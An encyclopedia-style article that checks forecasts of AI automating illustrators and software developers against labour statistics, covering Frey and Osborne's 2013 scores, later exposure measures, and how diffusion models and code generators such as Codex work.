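# Predicted and actual automation of artists and software engineers by generative AI

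## What a forecast of automation claims and how it can be checked

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The debate about their effect on jobs has centred on artists, above all illustrators and graphic designers, and software developers. Around 2020, most forecasters expected machines to take over physical and routine work first and creative work last. Image generators and coding assistants contradicted that expectation in 2022, and forecasters then predicted the end of illustrators, designers and programmers. As of late 2026, about four years of data on employment, hiring, freelance work and income are available to check both sets of forecasts.

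Predicted and actual automation are hard to compare because forecasters have used the same words for quite different claims. There is also no single statistic that gives a good count of artists or software engineers, even in the United States, where much of the usable data comes from.

### Four claims

"AI is automating illustration" can mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that AI can do a particular task, such as producing a usable book cover from a brief. Researchers summarise this ability as an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high exposure score is not a prediction of job losses.

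The claim that people use AI for a task at work is stronger than the claim that AI can do the task. Even when a system is good enough, workers may not use it, because a client forbids it or because checking the output takes as long as doing the task by hand. Observed exposure measures this with a count based on how people actually use AI, rather than on what it could do in principle. Task automation means that a machine does a task a worker used to do, though the job itself may well continue.

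Displacement means that workers lose jobs, commissions or hours because a machine does the work. Using AI doesn't necessarily displace workers. A designer who finishes in two hours what used to take four might lose half her income, or take on twice as many clients at a lower price. The economist Bessen (2026) argued in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that cheaper software production has so far created enough new demand to keep the number of developers rising.

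Occupational replacement means that an occupation largely disappears because machines do its work. This is the literal meaning of "the end of programmers". It is a much bigger claim than displacement, because an occupation can lose a fifth of its members to machines and still exist decades later.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of a stronger one. A benchmark result is evidence of what AI can do, and a survey of tool use is evidence of adoption, but neither shows whether workers have been laid off. People also make the reverse mistake of treating a growing headcount as evidence that the tools don't work.

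### Making a forecast scorable

Checking a hypothetical forecast such as "AI will replace illustrators by 2027" requires specifying the occupation, the measure, the date and the comparison with a world without AI.

A forecast about illustrators is hard to check because official US statistics don't count them separately. The official occupational classification groups them with painters and sculptors, and the household survey uses an even broader category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* includes them among 317,000 "artists and related workers".

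Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on the measure used. Suppose a forecast says AI will replace illustrators in a country that has 100 of them, 40 on staff and 60 freelance, all working 40 hours a week. By 2027 there are 38 on staff and 57 freelance, but the freelancers find only 20 hours of paid work a week. Headcount has fallen 5 percent and paid hours have fallen by a third. Someone scoring by headcount will say the forecast was wrong, while someone scoring by hours will say it is partly coming true. "Replace" also needs a numerical threshold set in advance, such as a fall of at least 80 percent, because otherwise people can pick one that suits them after the event.

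"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by the end. The bureau normally publishes its employer-survey estimates for May the following spring, so the figure for May 2027 would not come out until spring 2028.

The hardest part of checking a forecast is comparing actual employment with what it would have been without AI. If the number of illustrators falls by 10 percent while publishers and game studios are cutting every department, AI may have caused all of the fall or none of it. If the number holds steady in a market that would otherwise have grown by a quarter, AI may have done a lot of harm even though the headcount has not changed. Researchers cannot observe employment without AI, so they estimate it, for instance by extending the earlier trend or by looking at occupations with similar pay and employers but little exposure to AI. The first method can mislead if the trend started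 in an unusually good year, and the second if the comparison group had unrelated problems.

Bessen reported that the US had over 400,000 more software developers in early 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This refutes any forecast that the occupation would be gone by early 2026. It doesn't show whether AI reduced the number of developer jobs, because the increase might have been larger or smaller without AI.

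Official employment projections, the government's ten-year estimates of how many people will work in each occupation, can't serve as a baseline without AI because they already account for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10 percent more software developers by 2035, partly because it expects companies to want software for AI (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, revised August 2026). In *Computer Programmers*, it projects a 6 percent fall in employment from 2024 to 2034, partly because it expects companies to automate repetitive programming with AI. Both projections can be checked against actual employment, like any other forecast.

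A scorable version of the invented forecast might be "In May 2027, the paid hours of US illustrators, staff and freelance, will be at least 80 percent below the level that the 2012–2022 trend implies." This is much better, but no official table reports the paid hours of illustrators.

### Where the American figures come from

The biggest source is the employer survey, officially the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, it samples about 1.1 million workplaces, of which about two thirds respond, and covers some 830 occupations. Its sample size makes it the best source on small occupations, but it has a large gap because it covers only employees, which leaves out self-employed illustrators and freelance coders.

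The employer survey is also slow to show changes in employment. Each estimate pools six half-yearly rounds, so the May 2025 figures reach back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics discourages using the figures as a time series and warns that sudden changes appear "only gradually". Two new rounds replace the two oldest each year, so if employers cut jobs in an occupation by 30 percent overnight, the next annual estimate would show a fall of roughly 10 percent, the second roughly 20 percent, and the third the full 30 percent.

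The household survey, or Current Population Survey (CPS), is monthly and includes the self-employed, but its estimates are noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) states in *Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, a report to Congress, that the sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, and that the response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s percent in 15 years. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people. The 2025 table's estimate of 299,000 graphic designers is therefore based on about 85 respondents in a given month, and its estimate of 14,000 unemployed designers on about four. The table's high unemployment rate for web developers, 10.6 percent, is based on two or three unemployed respondents a month.

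The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) contains a formula for the size of this noise. For a monthly count x in a population of N people aged 16 and over, the standard error is

se(x) = √[(α + βN)(x − x²/N)]

where α and β are constants that the bureau publishes for each kind of estimate. Its worked example, on unemployed men, has α = 1,050.17, β = 0.00000883 and N = 250 million. With those constants, a count of 299,000 has a standard error of about 31,000, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 248,000 to 350,000. The right constants for graphic designers will be somewhat different, but the order of magnitude should hold. A real fall of a tenth could easily disappear in a single month's figure.

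Annual averages are steadier than monthly figures, but less steady than averages of twelve separate samples would be, because interviewers return to the same households. For that reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* limits the use of its published standard errors for comparisons over time to dates at least 17 months apart. The series also has a break in January 2026, when new population estimates lowered the estimated number of employed people by 1.4 million without any actual job losses, according to the Bureau's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*.

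A third official source, the American Community Survey, goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year. It includes the self-employed and is far less noisy than the household survey, but it is annual, comes out many months late, and relies on people's own short descriptions of their jobs. *Which occupation data should I trust*, from the labour-market data firm Chmura, compared census figures for California with the employer survey. Sampling error could explain the difference in protective services, but it was far too small to do so in most other occupation groups.

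Researchers who want something faster, or something on freelancers, turn to private data:

- Payroll records come from companies that process wages for other firms. They are monthly and very large, and they often include age, which makes them good for studying junior staff. They cover only that company's clients, who may not be typical, and they omit freelancers.
- Job postings are the usual stand-in for hiring, since the official survey of job openings has no breakdown by occupation. A posting is an intention. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and a firm can stop advertising without dismissing anybody.
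- Freelance platforms keep a record of commissions and prices, often to the day, so a researcher can compare the weeks before and after the release of a new tool. An illustrator who leaves the platform may have lost her living or may have found better clients elsewhere, and the data look the same.
- Professional bodies survey their members, and they can ask directly whether AI cost someone a commission. Members who have lost work have more reason to answer, and a respondent can't always know why a client stopped calling.

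### Developers, programmers and the two counts

American statistics divide software work into two occupations that many people in the trade would not separate. Software developers work out what users need and design the program, while computer programmers mainly write and test code to that design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the duties overlap in some businesses. Job titles do not reliably distinguish the two either. The *Computer Programmers* entry in O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations, includes "Java Developer" among the titles that programmers report.

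Statisticians are supposed to classify jobs by their duties. If a job fits two occupations, Bureau of Labor Statistics guidance is to choose the one that requires more skill or, if there is no difference, the one that takes up more of the worker's time. Someone who both designs and codes will therefore tend to count as a developer. If a programmer starts using AI to write code and spends the day on design, the statistics can show one fewer programmer and one more developer, even though the same person still has the job. The number of programmers was also falling long before generative AI. In FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the household survey, the number of full-time programmers drops from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007.

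Even for developers, the larger and better-known group, the sources are far apart. The official projections start from 1,717,800 in 2025. Bessen gives 2.5 million for February 2026, a monthly figure of the kind that only the household survey provides. Data USA's *Software developers*, a page on a website that compiles public statistics, has 2,019,249 for 2024, most likely from the American Community Survey. (The page describes the growth since 2018 as 75.8 percent a year. That is the total over six years, or about 10 percent a year.)

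| Source | Period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the official projections | 2025 (programmers: 2024) | 1,717,800 | 121,200 |
| Household survey, people in work | 2025 average | 2,254,000 | 381,000 |
| Household survey | February 2026 | about 2.5 million | – |
| Data USA | 2024 | 2,019,249 | – |

Different dates and monthly noise explain part of the gap between 1.7 and 2.5 million, but the gap within 2025 alone is still about 536,000. Missing freelancers don't explain this remaining gap, because the projections add self-employed people to the employer survey's count, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Overview*. Second jobs would push the difference the other way, since employers report jobs while households report people.

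Classification is therefore the most likely cause. In the employer survey, firms report titles and duties, and the bureau's staff choose the category. In the household survey, a member of the household describes the job. *Occupation Inflation in the Current Population Survey*, a Census Bureau working paper, followed the same respondents over time to identify false changes of occupation, and found evidence that people report more skilled and better-paid occupations than the ones they hold. Programmers reporting themselves as developers can't be the whole explanation, because the household survey has three times as many programmers as the projections do. Some of the surplus probably comes from related jobs. For example, the projections have 187,600 software testers, and the household survey has about 72,000. If the missing testers are being counted as developers, they would account for about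 a fifth of the gap.

For judging a forecast, staying with one source matters more than which count is used, since neither is the true one. Switching from the first source's 1.7 million to the second's 2.5 million would make the occupation appear to grow by 45 percent in about a year, and switching the other way would make it appear to shrink by nearly a third.

### Creative occupations and creative industries

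A similar problem arises with artists, because creative occupations and creative industries cover different groups of people. An occupation is a set of tasks, and an industry is a group of workplaces that make similar things. Creative occupations are jobs like illustrator or graphic designer in any industry, while creative industries include all employees in sectors such as film, publishing and design. An occupation can overlap less than expected with the industry associated with it. For example, only 10 percent of software developers work for software publishers, slightly fewer than in finance and insurance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics profile of the occupation.

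The official grouping by occupation also includes people who are not artists. A tenth of the roughly 3.7 million people in the household survey's category for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media are sports coaches and scouts. A headline about job losses in "the creative sector" may count a film studio's accountants but leave out a supermarket chain's leaflet designer, whose work an image generator is much more likely to affect.

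## Forecasts before 2022: creative work as the last to be automated

The best-known forecast of job automation is *The Future of Employment*, released at Oxford in September 2013 by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, and they placed illustrators, graphic designers and software developers among the safer workers. Their scores for individual occupations are the clearest written record of the belief that creative work would be automated last.

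### Why creativity looked like a barrier

In 2003 the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which nobody understands well enough to write down as rules. They expected computers to take over the routine ones. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. By 2013 computers could already do some tasks they had classed as non-routine. Google, for example, had announced in 2010 that it had cars driving themselves.

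Frey and Osborne attributed the change to data. With enough handwriting samples, programmers don't have to write rules for reading handwriting, because they can use the samples to measure objectively whether an algorithm is improving. Google likewise used United Nations documents in six languages to measure how close its translations came to a human translator's. Frey and Osborne concluded that machines could in principle already do almost any task for which enough data existed, unless the task faced one of three obstacles. Robots coped badly with cluttered rooms and irregular objects. Software lacked the social intelligence needed for persuasion, negotiation and care, and it also lacked creative intelligence.

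The low scores for artists rest on the argument about creativity. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Frey and Osborne defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable. They thought novelty was easier to automate than value. A program called AARON had made thousands of line drawings, which galleries around the world exhibited, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the style of particular composers. But to judge the value of its own work, a program needs a definition of what people find good that is clear enough to put into code, and people's views on that differ between cultures and change over the decades. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades" unless engineers found a way around this problem.

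This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Reading handwriting and translating had also resisted explicit rules, but computers had learned to do both from data. If enough pictures and human reactions to them could replace a written theory of taste, creativity could be automated the same way. The paper comes close to this idea when it discusses jokes. It says that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of measuring subtlety. It seems to treat both as a long way off.

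### How 70 judgements became 702 scores

Frey and Osborne started with the 903 occupations in the O*NET database. They merged entries to fit the official classification and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. For each, they read the job description and asked whether it was technically possible for state-of-the-art equipment to do the work, assuming the necessary data existed. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks. Otherwise it got a 0, even if machines could do nine tenths of the work. Accountants, paralegals and taxi drivers got a 1, while lawyers, physicists and waiters got a 0.

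Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, each measuring how much of some trait the job demands:

- For creativity, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.
- For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped or awkward spaces.

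The last step was a classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled cases how likely an unlabelled case is to belong to one class or the other. If x stands for an occupation's nine ratings, the classifier estimates a function f(x), which the authors describe as a measure of "automatability", and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

When f is zero, the probability is 50 percent. It approaches 100 percent as f becomes strongly positive and 0 percent as f becomes strongly negative. The authors modelled f with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of f but doesn't fix the function's shape in advance. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, f returns to zero and the probability to 50 percent.

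To check the method, they trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured the probability that the classifier would rank a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one. It averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model and 0.5 for guessing. That is a good result, but it only measures agreement with the experts' labels. It shows that the experts' opinions followed the nine traits consistently, but those opinions could still be wrong.

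The classifier's estimate could also contradict a label, since Frey and Osborne treated their own judgements as noisy. They labelled waiters 0, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. It gave surveyors, whom they had labelled 1, a probability of 38 percent.

Finally, they sorted the 702 occupations into three groups, with cut-offs at 30 and 70 percent. The low-risk group held 33 percent of employment, the middle group 19 percent and the high-risk group 47 percent. The famous 47 percent is therefore the share of 2010 jobs, about 65 million of them, in occupations that scored above 70 percent, not an estimate of how many jobs will disappear.

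### The scores for artists and software workers

The paper's appendix ranks the occupations from least to most automatable.

| Occupation, as named in 2010 | Probability of automation | Rank out of 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia artists and animators | 1.5% | 68 |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% | 130 |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4.2% | 131 |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | 161 |
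| Software developers, systems software | 13% | 181 |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 293 |

Heavy-truck drivers scored 79 percent, fast-food cooks 81 percent and roofers 90 percent. But some physical workers were rated much safer, such as electricians, who scored 15 percent, about the same as systems developers.

None of the six occupations in the table was among the 70 labeled by hand. Of the eleven art and design occupations on the list, only fashion designers had a hand label, and it was a 0. The artists' scores came entirely from their resemblance to other occupations, and originality was the trait that mattered most for that resemblance. O*NET defines originality as the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas or creative solutions to a problem.

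Frey and Osborne report that low-risk occupations average 51 on originality, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and high-risk occupations average 32, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The two groups are about three standard deviations apart. They are about two apart on persuasion and social perceptiveness, the traits with the next largest gaps. They are less than one apart on knowledge of the fine arts, because most low-risk occupations hardly need it either. Manual dexterity can't account for artists' low predicted risk, since the high-risk group needed more of it on average than the low-risk group.

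The path to an illustrator's score is easy to retrace. Labelled occupations that demand a lot of originality, such as fashion designer and physicist, had a 0. Illustrators demand a lot of it too, so the classifier put them near those occupations and gave them an f of roughly −3.1, which converts to 4.2 percent. At no point did anybody have to ask whether a machine could produce a usable illustration. (Because the classifier is non-linear and combines all nine traits, one cannot say exactly how much of the score is due to originality.)

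The programmers' 48 percent is closer to "don't know" than to a forecast that half of all programmers would lose their jobs. It corresponds to an f of about −0.1, very near the neutral value. An occupation scores near neutral when its traits match none of the labelled jobs, or match some of each kind.

It is also eleven times the score for application developers. The gap probably reflects the official distinction between designing software and coding to someone else's design, which could be meaningless for an individual worker. Someone who wrote Java for a bank had a forecast automation risk of 4 percent or 48 percent, depending on which category the employer's job description fit.

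Elsewhere in the same paper, Frey and Osborne were much less reassuring about software work: "Even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable". They pointed to algorithms that detect bugs, and to large databases of code from which algorithms might learn to write programs to a human's specification. They expected such algorithms to outdo human programmers eventually. This described coding assistants well, about eight years early. But it had no effect on the scores, because none of the nine traits measures how much recorded work in an occupation is available for a machine to learn from. Their own explanation of why automation was spreading implied that they should have measured this, and both code and pictures existed in enormous quantities.

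### What the authors claimed and how others read it

Frey and Osborne limited their claim in ways that later accounts often omitted. They estimated what machines could technically do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost. They left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also did not model partial automation, where a machine takes over some tasks and the worker spends the freed time on others.

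People who repeated the estimate often dropped the "perhaps". Even academic summaries shortened the result to 47 percent of jobs at high risk in the next 10 to 20 years, which readers could easily understand to mean that machines will take half of all jobs by the early 2030s. That last version turns an estimate of what is technically possible into a prediction of displacement.

"The Future of Employment" gives some grounds for reading it as a forecast. It describes most workers in transport and logistics as "likely to be substituted by computer capital" and suggests reading its probability scale as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated first. It gives no dates, but it predicts an order that can be checked without them. A first wave of automation would pass through transport, offices and factories. After a slowdown, a second wave would reach creative and social work,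 but only once engineers had overcome the remaining obstacles.

Frey and Osborne estimated that the probability of automation fell steeply as pay and education rose, so they concluded that low-skilled workers would have to acquire creative and social skills. Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Six years later, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) reviewed the field in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* and wrote that its most consistent finding was that automation would hit the least well-off hardest. Their own previous report, which had relied on expert assessments from the consultancy McKinsey, was among those they counted. Creative work had become the standard example of a job safe from automation. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a reappraisal ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had "firmly believed" it was safe, barring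 major leaps in technology.

### Scoring tasks, patents and abilities

Most jobs include both tasks that suit a machine and tasks that don't, which a single label for the whole job can't show. Later studies scored smaller units and added up the scores. They also covered only AI, whereas earlier studies had grouped it with robots and ordinary software.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated tasks for their "suitability for machine learning". The criteria came from interviews with leading experts, according to *How Will Machine Learning Transform Labor Market*. *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a slide deck on the project, reports that ten people rated each of 2,059 work activities in O*NET on a five-point scale. The researchers then applied the ratings to about 18,000 tasks and 950 occupations, weighting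 tasks by their importance in each job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations contained at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that few could be fully automated. They added that firms would usually have to redesign jobs to get the benefit. If artists and software workers fitted this general pattern, they could expect some of their tasks to be automated and their jobs to survive in a changed form. This forecast leaves open whether the redesigned jobs would be as numerous or as well paid.

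The ratings were based on the machine learning of the time. According to the slides, its recent progress consisted mostly of mapping inputs to outputs. Turning a written brief into a picture also maps an input to an output, but a rater in 2017 had no usable example to go by.

Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to avoid using raters. Muro and colleagues describe his method, which compares the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. Webb collected 16,400 AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network" and extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. He then looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. The more often an occupation's tasks matched the patents, and the more important those tasks were to the job, the higher its exposure. The published scores are in standard deviations from the average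 occupation.

On this measure, computer programmers scored 1.96, well inside the most exposed fifth of the workforce, and computer and mathematical occupations averaged 1.04. Arts and entertainment occupations scored 0.29, only a little above average, even though "generate" was one of the most common verbs in AI patents and "image" was one of its typical objects. The arts, entertainment and recreation industry, as distinct from those occupations, scored −0.19, slightly below average.

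Web developers, who also write code, scored −0.07, two standard deviations below programmers. It seems unlikely that AI would affect two such similar jobs so differently, so the score is probably sensitive to the verbs that O*NET's editors happened to choose. Patents avoid one weakness of expert opinion, because companies pay to file them and so have some reason to think the technology will sell. But patents describe only what inventors had thought of by the filing date.

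Muro and colleagues concluded that AI had "a distinctly white-collar bent". Exposure peaked at the 90th percentile of pay, and workers with a bachelor's degree were far more exposed than those without one. This reversed much of the earlier picture, but farming had the highest score of any occupational group, and factory production also ranked high. The researchers warned that exposure meant only that some effect was likely, good or bad, but added that Webb's work, based on the past effects of robots and software, suggested job losses.

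A third approach started from human abilities. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) linked measured progress in fields of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to the O*NET abilities that each field resembles. An occupation's score is an average over its abilities, weighted by their importance to the job. A 2021 version included image generation as one of its ten fields.

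Most of the fields have more to do with thinking and language than with strength or coordination, so desk jobs, including software work, scored high on exposure and manual jobs scored low. Illustrators were a less clear case because O*NET counts a steady hand and nimble fingers among the abilities they need, and AI had made little progress there. The method measured how far AI shared the artist's abilities, but a client cares only about the picture, which an image generator can produce without manual dexterity. Felten and his co-authors, too, presented exposure as neutral between helping workers and replacing them.

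These measures are less independent than they look, because all of them, including the 2013 scores, rely on O*NET's descriptions of what an illustrator or a programmer does. They still differ on software. Frey and Osborne placed programmers in the middle of the scale, but Webb's scores placed them near the top. The measures differed less on artists, and none identified artists as a group that AI would affect early.

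### Dissent before the image generators

Doubts about the expected order predate all of these scores. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This suggests that kitchen and construction work should be automated later than office work. Frey and Osborne accepted that perception and dexterity were hard to automate, but expected that redesigning tasks would avoid much of the difficulty, for example by moving construction work into factories or putting bar codes on warehouse floors to guide robots. They also considered office work, citing a McKinsey estimate that algorithms could do the work of about 140 million knowledge workers worldwide.

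Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the plainest prediction of the opposite order. In June 2021 he wrote on Twitter that AI would lower the price of work done in front of a computer much faster than the price of work in the physical world. He added that most people, himself included, had expected the opposite. Altman gave no method, figure or date, so his forecast is even looser than the Oxford one. He had information that most labour economists lacked, because his company was building image and code generators. He also had a commercial interest in people believing that these generators would work.

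His claim was about prices and not about jobs, since clients might respond to cheaper illustrations by ordering many more of them.

Altman disagreed with the earlier forecasts about which feature of a job protects it from automation. For Frey and Osborne it was originality, and they gave painters, sculptors and illustrators a single shared score. Altman instead separated physical work from work done on a computer, which splits that group. A sculptor does physical work, while an illustrator who draws on a tablet and emails the file is in the same category as a programmer, however original the drawing is.

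## 2022: image generators and coding assistants reverse the expected order

In the seventeen months after Altman's tweet, companies released tools that did part of the work of programmers and illustrators. The first was Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, opened a preview of it on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) described Copilot as suggesting whole lines or entire functions while the programmer types.

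On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) showed a photorealistic image of a dog that the system produced from the words "a corgi on a beach". Two competitors, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, opened to the public that summer. Stable Diffusion had 10 million users by October, according to Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes both prose and code.

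Copilot left its preview in June 2022, priced at $10 a month. GitHub (2022) reported that 1.2 million developers had taken part in the preview. In popular languages such as Python, Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in files where it was switched on. Developers accepted only 26 percent of its suggestions, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. Both figures can be true because one accepted suggestion can add many lines of code. Neither figure measures how much time Copilot saved.

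### Altman's new order

In *DALL•E 2*, a blog post from the day of the launch, Altman recalled that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and creative work "maybe someday". He now thought it would "go in the opposite order". As evidence, he compared two of his company's own technologies. Copilot made coders more productive but was "very far from being able to create a full program", while DALL-E 2 could both help artists and produce a "complete work". Altman expected AI to create many new jobs and make some existing ones "not very relevant", but he didn't say which jobs or when.

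His 2021 tweet had only separated physical work from computer work. The post also ranked the computer jobs, putting illustrators ahead of programmers.

Whether the order had reversed by April 2022 depends on the measure. Software was ahead in workplace use, because Copilot was already spreading among developers while OpenAI had only just begun a research launch of DALL-E 2. But image generators could finish more without help than coding assistants could. Altman offered no evidence about lost jobs or commissions, and none could have existed on the day of the launch.

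Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, reports that Altman told a conference in 2014 that computers were "nowhere near" handling cases that call for judgement, empathy or creativity. Nine years later, at the same conference, he said that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought".

Altman's 2014 view was more hedged than this contrast suggests. The conference remark correctly described the computers of the time. In *AI*, a blog post from the same year, he foresaw a "very natural division of labor" between people and machines, but only if nobody ever worked out how to make computers creative. He thought creativity would probably emerge from learning. He also used the word in an unusual sense, for a program that decides for itself what it wants to do. DALL-E 2 doesn't do this, since the user tells it what to draw. But an illustrator working to a brief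 doesn't choose the subject either, so a machine could do some of her paid work without being creative in Altman's sense.

### How noise becomes a picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images.

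Training begins by spoiling pictures. The researchers take a training image x₀ and mix in random noise over 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the image is left. A formula gives the result at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the settings Ho and his co-authors chose, the original image has a weight of only about 0.6 percent by the final step. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is its estimate. Because the researchers added the noise themselves, they know the right answer for every picture without anyone labeling it.

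To generate a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise, and different starting noise gives a different picture. The network estimates the noise, the computer removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh randomness, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times.

The 2020 models took no instructions and produced faces, churches and bedrooms that resembled their training photographs. DALL-E 2 let users describe the picture they wanted in a caption. Its first stage converts the caption into an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a matching picture would contain. A diffusion model then turns the embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024 (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

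Developers needed captioned pictures to train image generators, and the web had huge numbers of them. The text that already accompanied these pictures replaced expensive hand-made labels. *Image Generation Models* (2026) puts DALL-E 2's training set at roughly 650 million image-caption pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022) presented an open collection of 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text, and used it to replicate and fine-tune models including Stable Diffusion.

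In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought that a creative program would need an explicit definition of what people find good. Diffusion models avoid this requirement by reproducing regularities in pictures people have already made, and the user decides which results are good.

### Why finished pictures came before finished programs

A slightly wrong picture is more often usable than a slightly wrong program, which probably explains why pictures came first. The supply of data can't explain it, because code was plentiful too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected Codex's training data from 54 million public repositories and had 159 gigabytes of Python left after filtering.

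Writing about the new image generators, the venture capital firm a16z argued that creative work often has no "strict correctness constraints", whereas a person still has to verify a generated program, which takes nearly as much effort as writing it. Thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for a corgi on a beach, for example, and a client can choose between ten of them in a few seconds. Investors had an interest in promoting such tools, and the argument doesn't cover illustrations that must be accurate, such as surgical diagrams, where a misplaced artery makes the picture useless.

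Chen and his co-authors asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to one number, subtracts 4 from two others and returns the product of all four. Codex left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. The code looks tidy and runs without an error message, but these small errors make the answer wrong.

Such errors become more likely as programs grow. If each of a program's n steps is independently right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step program works 37 percent of the time. Codex was far less reliable. Chen and colleagues built test problems by chaining simple operations, such as converting text to lower case, and found that each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, five more operations reduce the success rate to one thirty-second of its original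 value. They noted that a human programmer who can chain two operations can chain any number.

Image generators made similar mistakes, such as giving one object the colour meant for another. The user could see the mistake at a glance and generate another picture.

Altman's comparison still exaggerated the difference, because a picture is a much smaller unit of work than a program. Codex could also finish small units, solving 28.8 percent of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, where GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, had solved none. The visual equivalent of a full program might be a picture book in which a character has to look the same on every page. The difference in size does matter for workers, though, because illustrators sell single pictures, while hardly any client pays for a single function.

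### Why code then advanced so fast

The strictness that held code back also made it easy to check. Programmers routinely write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The 164 problems given to Codex came with 7.7 tests each on average. Chen and his co-authors counted a problem as solved if the code passed all of its tests, and summarised the results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

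pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen attempts are failures. With 10 correct programs among 200, pass@1 is 5 percent and pass@10 is about 41 percent.

A model that usually fails is therefore still useful if there is a way to identify its correct attempts. The researchers had an improved version of Codex make 100 attempts at each problem. Submitting the attempt with the highest model confidence solved 44.5 percent of the problems, while using the tests to choose an attempt solved 77.5 percent.

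Tests also helped with training. To make the improved version, Chen's team gathered about 50,000 problems from programming contests and open-source projects, then had Codex attempt each one 100 times. They discarded the problems it never solved, assuming these were ambiguous or too hard. Training on the correct solutions to the rest raised first-attempt success from 28.8 to 37.7 percent. Other developers had models run their code, read the error messages and try again. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) found that this improved pass rates significantly. Later, developers used test results as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that each successful program made similar ones more likely. A computer can repeat this cycle millions of times without a person looking at the code.

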